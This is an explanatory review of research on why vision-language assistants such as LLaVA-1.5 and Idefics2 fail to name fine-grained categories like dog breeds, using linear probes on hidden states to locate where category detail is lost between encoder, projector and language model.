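# Probing vision-language assistants for image categories they fail to name

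## How an assistant names what is in a picture, and how a probe reads its hidden states

A vision-language assistant is a model that takes an image and text and generates text in response. It can usually name the broad kind of object in a photograph, such as a dog, a bird or a car, but it does worse with fine-grained categories, such as a dog breed, a bird species or a car model. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) assembled about a million questions on 280,000 images and found that recognition gets worse as the categories get narrower, and that the models still trail specialist systems.

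As a vision-language assistant generates an answer about a picture, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict the picture's category from these activations. The probe often picks the right category for a picture that the model names wrongly. Researchers interpret this result in three ways. The activations may still contain the category, so that only the naming fails. The model may lose some category detail between picture and text, with the probe using what remains. Or the probe's success may show little about what the model has learned, because the probe had its own training. Weighing these interpretations requires knowing which activations the probe uses and which ones the answer comes from.

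### From photograph to name

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its weights and training data are public and much of the probing work uses it. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The model is old by now, but its design is still current. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe this design as a common way to make a language model accept images.

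Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. Software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 pixels across. The vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The encoder here is CLIP, a network trained to give images and their matching captions similar vectors. This version of CLIP has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The layers pass information between patches, so each patch's vector also reflects the rest of the picture.

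The projector, a small network, then converts CLIP's vectors into inputs for the language model. In the first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the projector was a single matrix W that multiplied CLIP's output Z to give the inputs H = WZ. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers instead. Both projectors produce vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projector converts each patch's vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120.

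A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with one vector for each. The 576 converted patches enter as if they were tokens too. After them come the tokens of the question and a short marker that opens the model's reply. This whole sequence passes through the layers of the language model, 32 of them in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state, h for short. Each layer updates it by addition:

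new h = old h + a + f

The term a comes from attention, which gathers information from other positions in the sequence, and f comes from a small network that works on each position separately. In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the image tokens come before the question, the question's tokens can use information from the image, but not the reverse. Only the last position can use information from the whole sequence.

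The answer starts from that last position. The output layer is a matrix with one row for every word piece in the vocabulary, and it multiplies the final hidden state by each row to get a score. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the softmax. With uⱼ for the row of word piece j:

sⱼ = uⱼ · h  and  pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

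The model picks a token (a word or part of a word), usually a likely one, adds it to the sequence and runs again to pick the next one. A name such as "guinea pig" takes two tokens, so no single row of the output layer corresponds to it. The probability of the full name is the probability of its first token times the probability of the second given the first.

Training fits these parts to one another in two stages. For the first LLaVA, the developers trained only the projector in the first stage, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The CLIP encoder stayed frozen throughout. LLaVA-1.5 has the same two stages, with 558,000 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second.

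### The linear probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations, and adds that the method has known limits. The linear probe is the simplest version. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, defined it for image classifiers and compared it to a thermometer: one can put it in at any layer, and it takes a reading without changing the thing it measures. For a hidden state h of length d and a list of C categories, the probe computes

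p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix of C rows and d columns, and b is a list of C numbers. The result is one probability per category, and the highest one is the probe's prediction.

To fit the probe, a researcher runs the model once on each of N training images and stores the hidden state hᵢ together with the correct label yᵢ. The training then adjusts W and b to make the cross-entropy loss small:

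L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

The loss is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Only the probe is trained. The encoder, projector, language model and output layer stay frozen, and the model is no longer needed once the vectors are saved to disk. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The results that count are the trained probe's predictions on images that were not in the training set.

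Like the output layer, the probe multiplies a hidden state by a matrix and takes a softmax. Krojer and colleagues note that applying the output matrix directly to hidden states amounts to linear probing without the supervised training. The output matrix has rows for every word piece and has to work in every kind of conversation, whereas the probe's matrix has rows only for the categories on the list and is trained on labelled pictures of those categories.

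The model holds a hidden state for every token, about 600 for a picture and a short question, but the probe's formula takes only one h. Joining the hidden states of the 576 image tokens end to end, at 5,120 numbers each, would give almost 3 million numbers per picture. A probe for 120 dog breeds would then have more than 350 million weights. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many inputs may overfit, which would make its readings meaningless. Researchers therefore pool the hidden states into a single vector of 5,120 numbers, which reduces the probe to about 614,000 weights.

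Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tried two ways of pooling hidden states in LLaVA-1.5. The first uses only the last token's hidden state. After the final layer, the output layer computes the first word piece of the answer from the same vector that the probe reads. The second averages the hidden states of all tokens, both image and text. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, probed the successor model, LLaVA-NeXT, and averaged over the image tokens only.

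Zhang and colleagues gave the model each picture with the question "What type of object is in this photo?" and took the hidden states after the last layer. They trained the probe on these states for 500 passes through the training images, using the Adam optimiser, and reported the highest accuracy it reached on the validation images at any point. This inflates the accuracy somewhat, because the same images are used to choose the best point and to measure accuracy there. They treated the probes on CLIP the same way, so comparisons between the two kinds of probe are less affected.

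### Three accuracies

Most of the argument about probing turns on three numbers for the same set of images.

The encoder baseline is the accuracy of a linear probe on the vision encoder's output, before the projector and the language model process it. It indicates how much category detail that output contains. CLIP can also classify without a probe by comparing the picture's vector with the vector of a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a beagle", and taking the closest match. On ImageNet, the best-known image collection, Zhang and colleagues got 74.8% from CLIP by matching sentences and 85.2% with a probe, so readers comparing CLIP's accuracy across papers need to check which method each paper used.

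Probe accuracy, without further qualification, means the accuracy of a probe on the hidden states of the language model.

The accuracy of the stated answer is measured from the generated text. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the category's name, and Yu and colleagues apply the same rule to their short-answer questions. Under this rule, "a dog" counts as wrong for a beagle, although it is true. The question may or may not list the possible names. A probe in effect always has the list, since it has one output for each category and no others.

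The probe-answer gap is probe accuracy minus the accuracy of the stated answer. The encoder baseline minus probe accuracy roughly estimates how much information was lost between the encoder and the probed layer. The estimate is rough because a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the categories, not how much information the vectors contain. Alain and Bengio placed probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probe after the first block misclassified 94% of ImageNet validation images, and the probe after the last block misclassified 31%. The later blocks made the categories easier to separate without any new information about the image, by rearranging what they received into a form that suits a linear classifier. A language model could in principle do the same, and a probe on its hidden states could then beat the encoder baseline.

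### The image sets

Six public collections supply most of the pictures:

- ImageNet has 1,000 categories of mostly everyday objects and animals, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.
- Flowers102 has 102 kinds of flower. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, lists 2,040 training images and 6,149 test images.
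- Stanford Cars has 196 classes of car and 16,185 images, by the count in *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015).
- Stanford Dogs has 120 breeds, which Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, chose partly because the classes differ so little from one another. The catalogue of the software library TensorFlow lists 12,000 training images and 8,580 test images.
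- CUB-200-2011, or CUB for short, has 200 categories of bird and 11,788 images.
- FGVC-Aircraft has 10,000 images of 100 aircraft models. *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (2013) describes many of the differences as subtle. One of them is the difference between a Boeing 737-300 and a 737-400.

The probe trains on 20 photographs of each flower, 100 of each dog breed and about 1,280 of each ImageNet category. Stanford Dogs consists of ImageNet pictures, and Caltech warns that the bird set it hosts also overlaps with ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet may therefore already have been trained on some of the bird test photographs.

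### Why outsiders cannot probe closed models

A probe requires a model's hidden states, which are easy to get if the model is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run it. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts hidden states from 16 families of open models. The toolkit attaches a small function to the layer of interest, and the function copies that layer's output into a database each time the model processes a picture and a prompt.

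Users of a commercial assistant send queries to the provider's computers and get replies. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls this black-box access, or grey-box access if the provider also returns some probabilities. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, observe that most widely deployed language models provide at most the logarithms of these output probabilities. The probabilities are computed after the output layer, so they contain no information about anything that layer ignores. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that open weights suffice for many questions about a model's inner workings, though not for all.

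The company that owns a closed model can probe it, but everyone else can measure only the stated answer, so nearly all the evidence on the other two numbers comes from open models. It is uncertain whether this evidence applies to closed models. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models, open and closed, on classification tasks and found that models that agree on an answer often differ in which parts of the input led to it.

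### A toy example

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers instead of several thousand. It is (5, 1) for a photograph of a beagle and (5, −1) for one of a basset hound. The first number is large for any dog, and the second depends on the breed. The output layer has a row for each of three words: dog (1, 0), beagle (0.6, 0.2) and basset (0.6, −0.2).

For the beagle, the score of "dog" is 1 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 5. "Beagle" gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2, and "basset" gets 2.8. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 78%, 13% and 9%, and the model outputs "dog". For the basset, the two breeds swap scores and the output is again "dog". "Beagle" would score higher than "dog" only if the second number exceeded 10.

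A probe with two categories, trained on the same hidden states, can give the first number zero weight, with the rows (0, 1) for beagle and (0, −1) for basset and with b at zero. The beagle picture then scores 1 for beagle and −1 for basset, and the basset picture scores the reverse. The probe's accuracy is 100% and that of the stated answer is 0%, which is the largest possible probe-answer gap.

In this version the output layer does register the breed. Restrict the choice to the two breed names and the correct one wins each time, 3.2 to 2.8. But change the breed rows to beagle (0.7, 0) and basset (0.5, 0), and leave everything else alone:

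| Breed rows | Photograph | Scores: dog, beagle, basset | Free answer | Choice between the breeds | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.2) | beagle | 5, 3.2, 2.8 | dog | beagle | beagle |
| (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.2) | basset | 5, 2.8, 3.2 | dog | basset | basset |
| (0.7, 0) and (0.5, 0) | beagle | 5, 3.5, 2.5 | dog | beagle | beagle |
| (0.7, 0) and (0.5, 0) | basset | 5, 3.5, 2.5 | dog | beagle | basset |

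The free answers and the probe's predictions are the same as before, but the restricted choice is now "beagle" for every picture, which is no better than guessing. Both photographs produce identical scores, so a user could not tell the two dogs apart even with every output probability.

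## The case that the category survives and only the naming fails

In the toy example, the hidden state differed between the two breeds, but the model answered "dog" both times. Some researchers think real vision-language assistants fail in much the same way. On their view, the vision encoder encodes the difference between similar categories, and the projector and language model preserve most of it, but the model fails at the end, when it has to turn a hidden state into a name.

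Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gap between having information and expressing it. They suggest that the model picks its next word from a vocabulary of more than 10,000, and that its training included too little data to align that vocabulary with the visual vectors. They compare the model to image networks trained on unlabelled pictures, which learn to separate kinds of object but need a linear layer trained on labelled examples before anyone can read off the kinds. The comparison is slightly awkward for their view because such networks have never learned any names, so the linear layer supplies the names rather than recovering them.

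### The probes on LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2

Zhang and colleagues probed two models. LLaVA-1.5-7B has the CLIP encoder and two-layer projector described in the previous section. BLIP-2 has a stronger encoder, EVA-G, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its projector is more elaborate, a small network that uses attention to gather information from the encoder's vectors. The images came from ImageNet, Flowers102, Stanford Cars and Caltech101. Caltech101 has 101 fairly broad object classes, with about 4,300 training images and as many test images.

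The researchers asked both models the open question described earlier, with no list of names, and probed the hidden states after the last layer. They trained the probes in batches of 512 pictures with a learning rate of 0.001. Last-token pooling and average pooling gave results within two points of each other, but probes at most other positions did much worse. The table shows the results for average pooling, which did at least as well as last-token pooling in every case. The last two columns are differences in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

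| Model | Image set | Encoder baseline | Probe | Stated answer | Baseline minus probe | Probe-answer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ImageNet | 85.2 | 77.1 | 22.8 | 8.1 | 54.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Flowers102 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 90.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Stanford Cars | 91.5 | 82.8 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Caltech101 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 47.1 | 0.3 | 50.2 |
| BLIP-2 | ImageNet | 86.5 | 81.4 | 25.3 | 5.1 | 56.1 |
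| BLIP-2 | Flowers102 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 27.0 | 0.3 | 71.9 |
| BLIP-2 | Stanford Cars | 94.3 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 92.6 |
| BLIP-2 | Caltech101 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 46.9 | 0.5 | 51.1 |

In every row, the accuracy of the probe on the hidden states is much closer to that of the encoder than to that of the stated answer. On ImageNet, LLaVA's text is 62.4 points less accurate than the probe on CLIP, but only 8.1 of those points (13%) are lost before the last hidden state. On flowers, 2.4 of the 92.7 points are lost before that state. Guessing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes would give 0.1% accuracy, so a probe that reaches 77.1% must be getting the category from the hidden states. Training the probe could not have recovered the category if the projector and language model had erased it.

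The zeros on Stanford Cars reflect the scoring rule as much as model ability, because an answer counts as correct only if it includes the full label, with make, model, body style and year. GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored 0.1% on the same open question and 58.2% when the question listed the names. The gaps of 82.8 and 92.6 points therefore overstate the failure.

On ImageNet the wording of the labels matters less. Accepting synonyms, such as "crampfish" for "electric ray", raised LLaVA's score only from 22.8% to 24.6%. Even when Zhang and colleagues had the model score every class name instead of writing freely, its best result was 47.6%, almost 30 points below the probe.

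Both models are several years old, but newer ones still fall short of their encoders. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) tested 15 later models on ImageNet, flowers, pets and food, with five possible names for each picture. The four wrong names were those that another CLIP model scored as most similar to the picture. The best model, Qwen2-VL, was 4.6 points behind its own encoder. Molmo, which does well on general questions about pictures, scored 68.4% against 86.7% for its encoder. The encoders classified pictures by matching them to sentences, without a trained probe, so extra training on labelled pictures cannot explain their lead. Ghosh and colleagues did not probe hidden states, so their comparison does not show where in the model accuracy is lost.

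### How near the probe comes to the encoder

Zhang and colleagues call LLaVA's 77.1% on ImageNet close to CLIP's 85.2%, and conclude that the hidden states preserve most of the information needed for classification. This is reasonable given that the probe keeps about 90% of the encoder's accuracy, but less so given the error rates. The probe misclassifies 22.9% of the 50,000 photographs and the encoder baseline 14.8%, so the probe makes about 50% more errors, or about 4,000 more.

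LLaVA's error rate doubles on cars, from 8.5% to 17.2%. It nearly triples on flowers, from 1.4% to 3.8%, though that increase is only a small number of pictures. The encoder and the probe are practically level only on Caltech101, which has broad classes. They differ there by about 13 pictures out of 4,331, which could easily be chance.

"Near-encoder accuracy" describes BLIP-2 better than LLaVA. BLIP-2's errors increase by 30% to 38% on each of the four sets, and on cars it loses 1.7 points while LLaVA loses 8.7. Passing a picture through a language model therefore does not have to cause a large loss. The two models differ in encoder, projector, language model and training data, so the comparison does not show which of these explains the gap.

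Differences in training length may make the accuracy of the probes on LLaVA and BLIP-2 look slightly closer to that of the probes on the encoders than it is. The probes on LLaVA and BLIP-2 ran for 500 passes, while those on the encoders ran for 300, or 40 on ImageNet. A longer run gives a probe more time to fit and, because the reported accuracy is the highest one reached, more chances of a lucky peak.

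The encoder baseline classifies CLIP's single summary vector for the whole picture, whereas LLaVA receives the 576 patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the patch vectors must contain at least as much information, because CLIP's last layer computes the summary from them. This is nearly right, but the last layer also uses the summary vector's own earlier state, which LLaVA leaves out.

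Zhang and colleagues gave no error bars, saying the results were statistically significant. This hardly matters for the large differences. With 50,000 photographs, the sampling error of an accuracy near 77% is about 0.2 points, so the 8.1-point loss on ImageNet and the 54.3-point gap are both real. For differences of half a point or less, repeated training runs would be needed to tell a loss from noise.

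In *CARPE*, Lee, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeated the comparison with three assistants on Caltech101, Flowers102, DomainNet and Mini-ImageNet. The generated answers were again far less accurate than CLIP, and probes on the models' final output closed much of the gap. Lee and colleagues averaged the results over the four collections, which could hide a loss that affects mainly flowers.

They conclude that the hidden states keep most of the category information. Yet they also suspect that the language model partly distorts the encoder's vectors, so their remedy feeds those vectors into the model a second time, close to the output. After training that included ImageNet, the modified LLaVA-1.5 named 15.4% of the flowers. Ordinary training on ImageNet left it at 6.7%, where it had started. The improvement is some evidence against the idea that nothing important was missing, though it may come from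 the trainable layers the remedy added rather than from restored detail.

### Pet breeds in pictures and in words

Even if the hidden states contain the breed, the model might fail to name it because its language model has never learned what the breed is like. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Boosting the Power of Fine-Grained Visual Recognition*, tested both possibilities on Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model whose vision encoder, SigLIP, is a relative of CLIP. They used pictures from Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds.

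Each photograph was run through the model without a question, and a linear probe was trained on the hidden states after the last layer. Using the last token's hidden state, the probe was 94.99% accurate, against 95.28% for a probe on SigLIP's summary vector. The error rates are 5.0% and 4.7%, so the probe is close to the encoder on this set. Averaging over the tokens widened the gap. Accuracy was then 90.24%, against 94.44% for SigLIP's averaged output, which is about three-quarters more errors with the same model and photographs.

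The input included no question, so Idefics2 would not have computed an answer from the probed hidden state. The result shows that information about the breed persists through all the layers of the language model, but not that it reaches the position where a reply begins. Zhang and colleagues' last-token probes tested that position in LLaVA and reached 94.5% on flowers and 81.0% on cars.

Idefics2's accuracy on these breeds depends heavily on how the question is asked. It scored 81.28% when it could choose from a short list of names. He, Geng and Peng (2026) later tested it on the same collection without a list in *Fine-R1*, and only about 11% of its answers contained the right name. Providing the breed names evidently helps a great deal, which fits the view that the model gets enough information from the picture but has trouble producing the name. However, a short list also makes guessing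 much easier.

He and colleagues tested the language model's knowledge of breeds with text alone. They had Idefics2 write 200 brief descriptions of each breed's distinguishing features, then replaced the breed's name with words such as "this" so that a classifier could not look for the name. They passed the descriptions back through the model and trained a linear probe on half of them to predict the breed. On the other half, the probe was right 92.51% of the time with the last token's hidden state and 90.41% with the average hidden state. Guessing would be right less than 3% of the time. Probes on SigLIP's text encoder reached at most 87.78%.

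The result suggests that Idefics2 associates each breed with its own set of features, but it does not show that the features are correct. A model that consistently described beagles as blue and basset hounds as green would also pass the test. The test descriptions also came from the same prompt as the training descriptions, so the probe may have picked up stock phrases that Idefics2 repeats for a given breed.

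In the same paper, He and colleagues also built descriptions from the photographs themselves. Other models answered questions about features such as colour, shape and texture, and a language model summarised the answers. A probe sorted these descriptions into breeds with 68.27% accuracy, compared with 92.51% for descriptions written from the breed name. Part of the drop may come from visual details that are hard to put into words. But part probably arises because descriptions written from a name vary less than real animals do, which would make 92.51% an overestimate of useful knowledge.

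### From the probes to a faulty link

He and colleagues use these results to argue by elimination. To name a breed, a model must extract the visual details that set the breed apart, know what the breed is like, and link the picture to the name. The picture probe indicates that the model extracts the details, and the description probe indicates that it has the knowledge. Because the model still names many breeds wrongly, He and colleagues infer that the link is at fault. They call the problem misalignment between visual objects and category names.

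The inference works only if sight, knowledge and link cover all the possible causes, and they may not. A model can have all three and still answer "dog" because it wasn't asked for a breed. "Intact" also has to mean good enough for the task. An error rate of 5.0% instead of 4.7% easily meets that standard, but it is less clear that LLaVA's doubled error rate on cars does.

The evidence is strongest for vision. It includes Zhang and colleagues' probes, the picture probe on Idefics2 and the repeat by Lee and colleagues. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) adds evidence from a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Tan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the model's image tokens at three points: after the vision encoder, after the projector and after the last layer of the language model. They used pictures of birds from CUB and of 4,271 kinds of plants from the nature-watching project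 iNaturalist, with separate classifiers for each level of the biological classification, from broad groups down to species. Accuracy was about the same at all three points. When the model had to answer in text, choosing from four similar names with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, it chose the right bird species in 65.5% of cases and the right plant in 41.6%.

The claim that the assistants retain knowledge of the category is more contested, and only the description probe supports it directly. Tan and colleagues also tested the language models inside several open-weight assistants with text-only questions and found that they lacked much of the standard biological classification. They therefore attribute the failure to the language model rather than its link to the image.

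He and colleagues looked at descriptions of a breed's features, while Tan and colleagues looked at whether a model can place a species in its family and order. Both results could hold, since a birdwatcher can recognise a robin without knowing its family. But Tan and colleagues also found that the language models' hidden states for category names contained cues about the classification that the models failed to use in their answers. This weakens the description probe, which measured only whether a model has the information, because a model can have information and fail to express it even when no picture is involved.

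A training experiment by Ghosh and colleagues also suggests that a lack of knowledge can limit accuracy. When they rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 with a stronger language model, Qwen2-7B, in place of the original Vicuna-7B, accuracy on their five-way questions rose by 7.5 points on average. All versions already answered in the right format, so Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gain to better knowledge of the names offered as answers. But scores on general questions about pictures rose by about as much, so the stronger language model may instead be better at using the visual information it receives.

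Besides ruling out other explanations, He and colleagues have some direct evidence that the weak point is the link between pictures and names. They ran 120 dog pictures and their breed names separately through Idefics2 and plotted the hidden states. The pictures and the names formed separate groups. They also calculated the cosine similarity between pictures and their correct names, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.15 for the pet images and averaged 0.13 over six image sets. Training that pulled pictures, descriptions and names together raised the average to 0.27, and multiple-choice accuracy rose from 65.95% to 76.84%.

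This is weaker evidence than it looks. To answer correctly, the model only has to score the right name above the wrong ones, so the name's similarity to the picture need not be high. The model also doesn't compare the hidden states of the picture and the name when it answers, because the output layer has its own row for each word piece. When He et al. left out the step that pulls the vectors together and trained only on classification questions, accuracy still reached 76.13%. Better alignment accounts for less than a point of the improvement.

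He, Geng and Peng provide a stronger test by comparing a model before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe a picture, list candidate names and compare them before answering, using a few photographs for each category. The training covered 60% of the categories in each of six image sets. They then asked whether the training had improved the visual details, the knowledge of categories, or the use of that knowledge.

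Training barely changed how well a linear probe could separate the CUB birds. A probe on the averaged image tokens after the last layer classified 84.26% of them correctly before training and 85.00% after. The model's open answers improved much more. The share with the right name rose from 48.78% to 66.09% for species in the training set and from 22.33% to 30.68% for other species. Without an encoder baseline, the study cannot show how much visual detail the model had lost before the last layer, but it does show that the stated answer can improve a lot with the detail that remains.

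The test is less informative about what the model knows. The researchers checked whether the model represents species of the same genus as more alike than species of different genera. The difference in similarity was 0.009 before training and 0.053 after, and the change was not statistically significant. They conclude that training did not add knowledge about the species. But the difference was almost zero before training, so this test found little knowledge of genera then and cannot support the claim that the knowledge was there all along.

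One test of how the model used its knowledge was to ask it whether a bird belonged to a named species, with the right name in some questions and a wrong one in others. In a plot of the last hidden states, the questions with right names were easier to tell apart from those with wrong names after training, as one would expect if the training had repaired a link between picture and name.

When the model chose from four species names, its accuracy on birds rose from 65.40% to 86.79% for species in the training set, and from 58.98% to 79.10% for species outside it. These results count against a simpler explanation, that the model had learned to reply with a species where it used to reply "bird". That change could raise the score for open answers without any better recognition, but in the multiple-choice test every option is already a species.

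## The case that category detail is lost on the way

Every probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2 scored 0.3 to 8.7 points below the encoder baseline. The baselines were not perfect either. Some researchers think losses like these matter more than the failure to produce a name. An assistant passes each picture through an encoder, a projector and a language model, and any of them can blur the difference between two similar categories.

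Category detail lost in the encoder or the projector can explain why an assistant trails a specialist classifier, but not why LLaVA named 5.9% of flowers when a probe on its last hidden states classified 96.2% correctly. If the encoder produces almost the same vectors for two species of gull, the probe on the language model's hidden states and the assistant will both confuse them, so the gap between their accuracies stays roughly the same. A loss in the projector has the same effect, because the probed hidden states come after it.

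If a large loss occurred inside the language model, the probe after the last layer would do about as badly as the stated answer. One group found this pattern in several models, including LLaVA-1.5, so the language model is the most disputed of the three stages.

### Losses in the vision encoder

Yu and colleagues trained linear probes on the visual features of four open-weight assistants and compared vision-language models with the best specialist classifiers.

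| Visual features | FGVC-Aircraft | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 62.46 | 80.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 62.07 | 79.07 |
| Qwen3-VL | 55.65 | 77.29 |
| InternVL3 | 45.42 | 73.90 |
| Specialist classifier | 95.40 | 97.30 |

The newer models do no better than LLaVA, and the probe on InternVL3 misclassifies more than half of the aircraft. Specialist models do better partly because their whole network is trained for the task, while a probe adds only one trained layer. A linear probe may also miss detail that the language model can use. Qwen2.5-VL picked the right aircraft in 94.84% of multiple-choice questions, though a list of options makes the task easier.

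How an encoder is trained seems to matter more than its size. Yu and colleagues found that contrastive training, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart, produced categories that were easier to separate than training to generate text or to fill in missing parts of the input. DINOv2-B, a small encoder trained on images alone, beat the larger BEiT3-L by 8.08 points on CUB and 9.49 on Stanford Dogs. Moving to the two larger versions of DINOv2 added only 0.6 and then 0.3 points on average. The training method doesn't explain the low scores in the table, because Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 also had contrastive training at some stage.

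Ghosh and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with DFN-CLIP, a larger encoder that recognises objects better. Accuracy on their five-way questions rose by 4.5 points, while scores on general questions about pictures rose by only 1.2. The original encoder was evidently limiting fine-grained recognition. But the gain on the five-way questions was smaller than the 7.5 points from a stronger language model, and it fell to 2.8 points when they skipped the first training stage.

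Much newer models still fail on some distinctions. In *Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name*, Su and Kreshuk (2026) gave five open-weight assistants drawings of ants with one body part coloured green and asked them to pick its name from nine options. The models recognised antennae at least 96.9% of the time. For mandibles, the jaws, none did better than the 11.1% expected from guessing, and Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, got 0.4%.

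Su and Kreshuk suggest that the models attach an unfamiliar part to a familiar concept, and that the encoder may preserve fine structure less well when it matches no familiar concept. Their analysis of the encoder is consistent with this but does not establish it. Another of their results suggests that the encoder does preserve much of the shape. When asked which of two ants had longer mandibles, Qwen3.8 was right 38.6% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When the mandibles were coloured green and called "the object", it was right 81.4% of the time.

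An encoder can also register a detail that has no effect on the answer. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and tested six assistants on 83 pictures. Probes on the models' encoders could tell blurred pictures from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Blurring changed the most likely first token of the answer for only 2% to 11% of the pictures. Some of this contrast is expected, because Zhang had selected pictures for which the blur hardly affected Qwen3-VL's output. The test also involved blur rather than categories, but it suggests that the encoder may not be at fault for every wrong answer.

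### Losses in the projector

Yu and colleagues measured the projector's effect most directly. They trained linear probes on LLaVA's visual features before and after projection, then retrained the projector on text that named the fine-grained category in each picture and probed its output again.

| Image set | Before projector | After projector | After retrained projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 79.77 | 73.17 | 75.06 |
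| Stanford Dogs | 81.24 | 78.14 | 80.69 |
| Stanford Cars | 87.57 | 83.90 | 85.63 |
| Food-101 | 94.27 | 93.35 | 94.32 |
| DeepFashion | 69.94 | 67.30 | 67.75 |

The original projector lowers the probe's accuracy by 3.39 points on average. The loss is largest for birds, where the probe makes about a third more errors after projection than before. Retraining the projector recovers a little under half of the average loss. It recovers all of the loss for food and most of it for dogs, but less than a third for birds. Longer, more detailed captions recover only about a third of a point on average.

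Yu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the loss. The first is that the encoder's vectors and the language model's vectors have different structures, so converting one into the other may distort them. The second is that training captions are often too general. If the caption for a photograph of a beagle mentions only a dog, it doesn't train the projector to preserve the details that distinguish a beagle from other dogs. The retraining results support the second reason, at least for dogs and food.

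A drop in a linear probe's accuracy doesn't have to mean that information has gone. The first LLaVA's projector, a single matrix W, turned each vector z into a longer one, Wz. A matrix of this kind normally has a left inverse V, so that VWz = z. If a probe with weights A works on z, then a probe with weights AV works equally well on the projected vector:

(AV)(Wz) = Az

LLaVA-1.5 puts a nonlinear function between two matrices. After that step, a flat boundary between two breeds may become curved. A linear probe can't reproduce a curved boundary, so it would separate the breeds less well even if the difference between them is still there.

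*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to reverse the projector and measured how much of the encoder's output it could recover. For LLaVA, the average squared error on COCO photographs was 0.087. The vectors were normalised, so a network that always guessed the average would have an error of about 1. Most of the variation in the encoder's output was therefore recoverable. The small remainder could still matter for fine-grained categories, since the difference between two similar breeds may be a tiny part of that variation.

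The errors were far larger for Idefics2 (0.796) and Qwen2.5-VL (1.069). Their projectors compress the picture from 576 vectors to 64 in Idefics2 and 144 in Qwen2.5-VL, so some loss is likely. But an error above 1 is no better than guessing the average, which may mean that the network trained to reverse the projector failed to learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate losses in the projector from the limits of that network.

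They also measured how the projector changes which pictures are close to one another. For a picture x, they took its k nearest neighbours before projection, N(x), and after it, N′(x), and calculated the share that stayed the same:

R(x) = |N(x) ∩ N′(x)| / k

On CUB, the average was 40% for LLaVA, 39% for Idefics2 and 8% for Qwen2.5-VL. A search for other photographs of the same species among each bird photograph's nearest neighbours tested whether the reshuffling harmed recognition. The table gives the percentage of searches that found a match among the five nearest pictures, using two measures of closeness.

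| Model | Distance, before | Distance, after | Inner product, before | Inner product, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.82 | 17.22 | 24.78 | 20.49 |
| Idefics2 | 30.81 | 25.28 | 30.98 | 25.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.74 | 26.44 | 24.23 | 26.70 |

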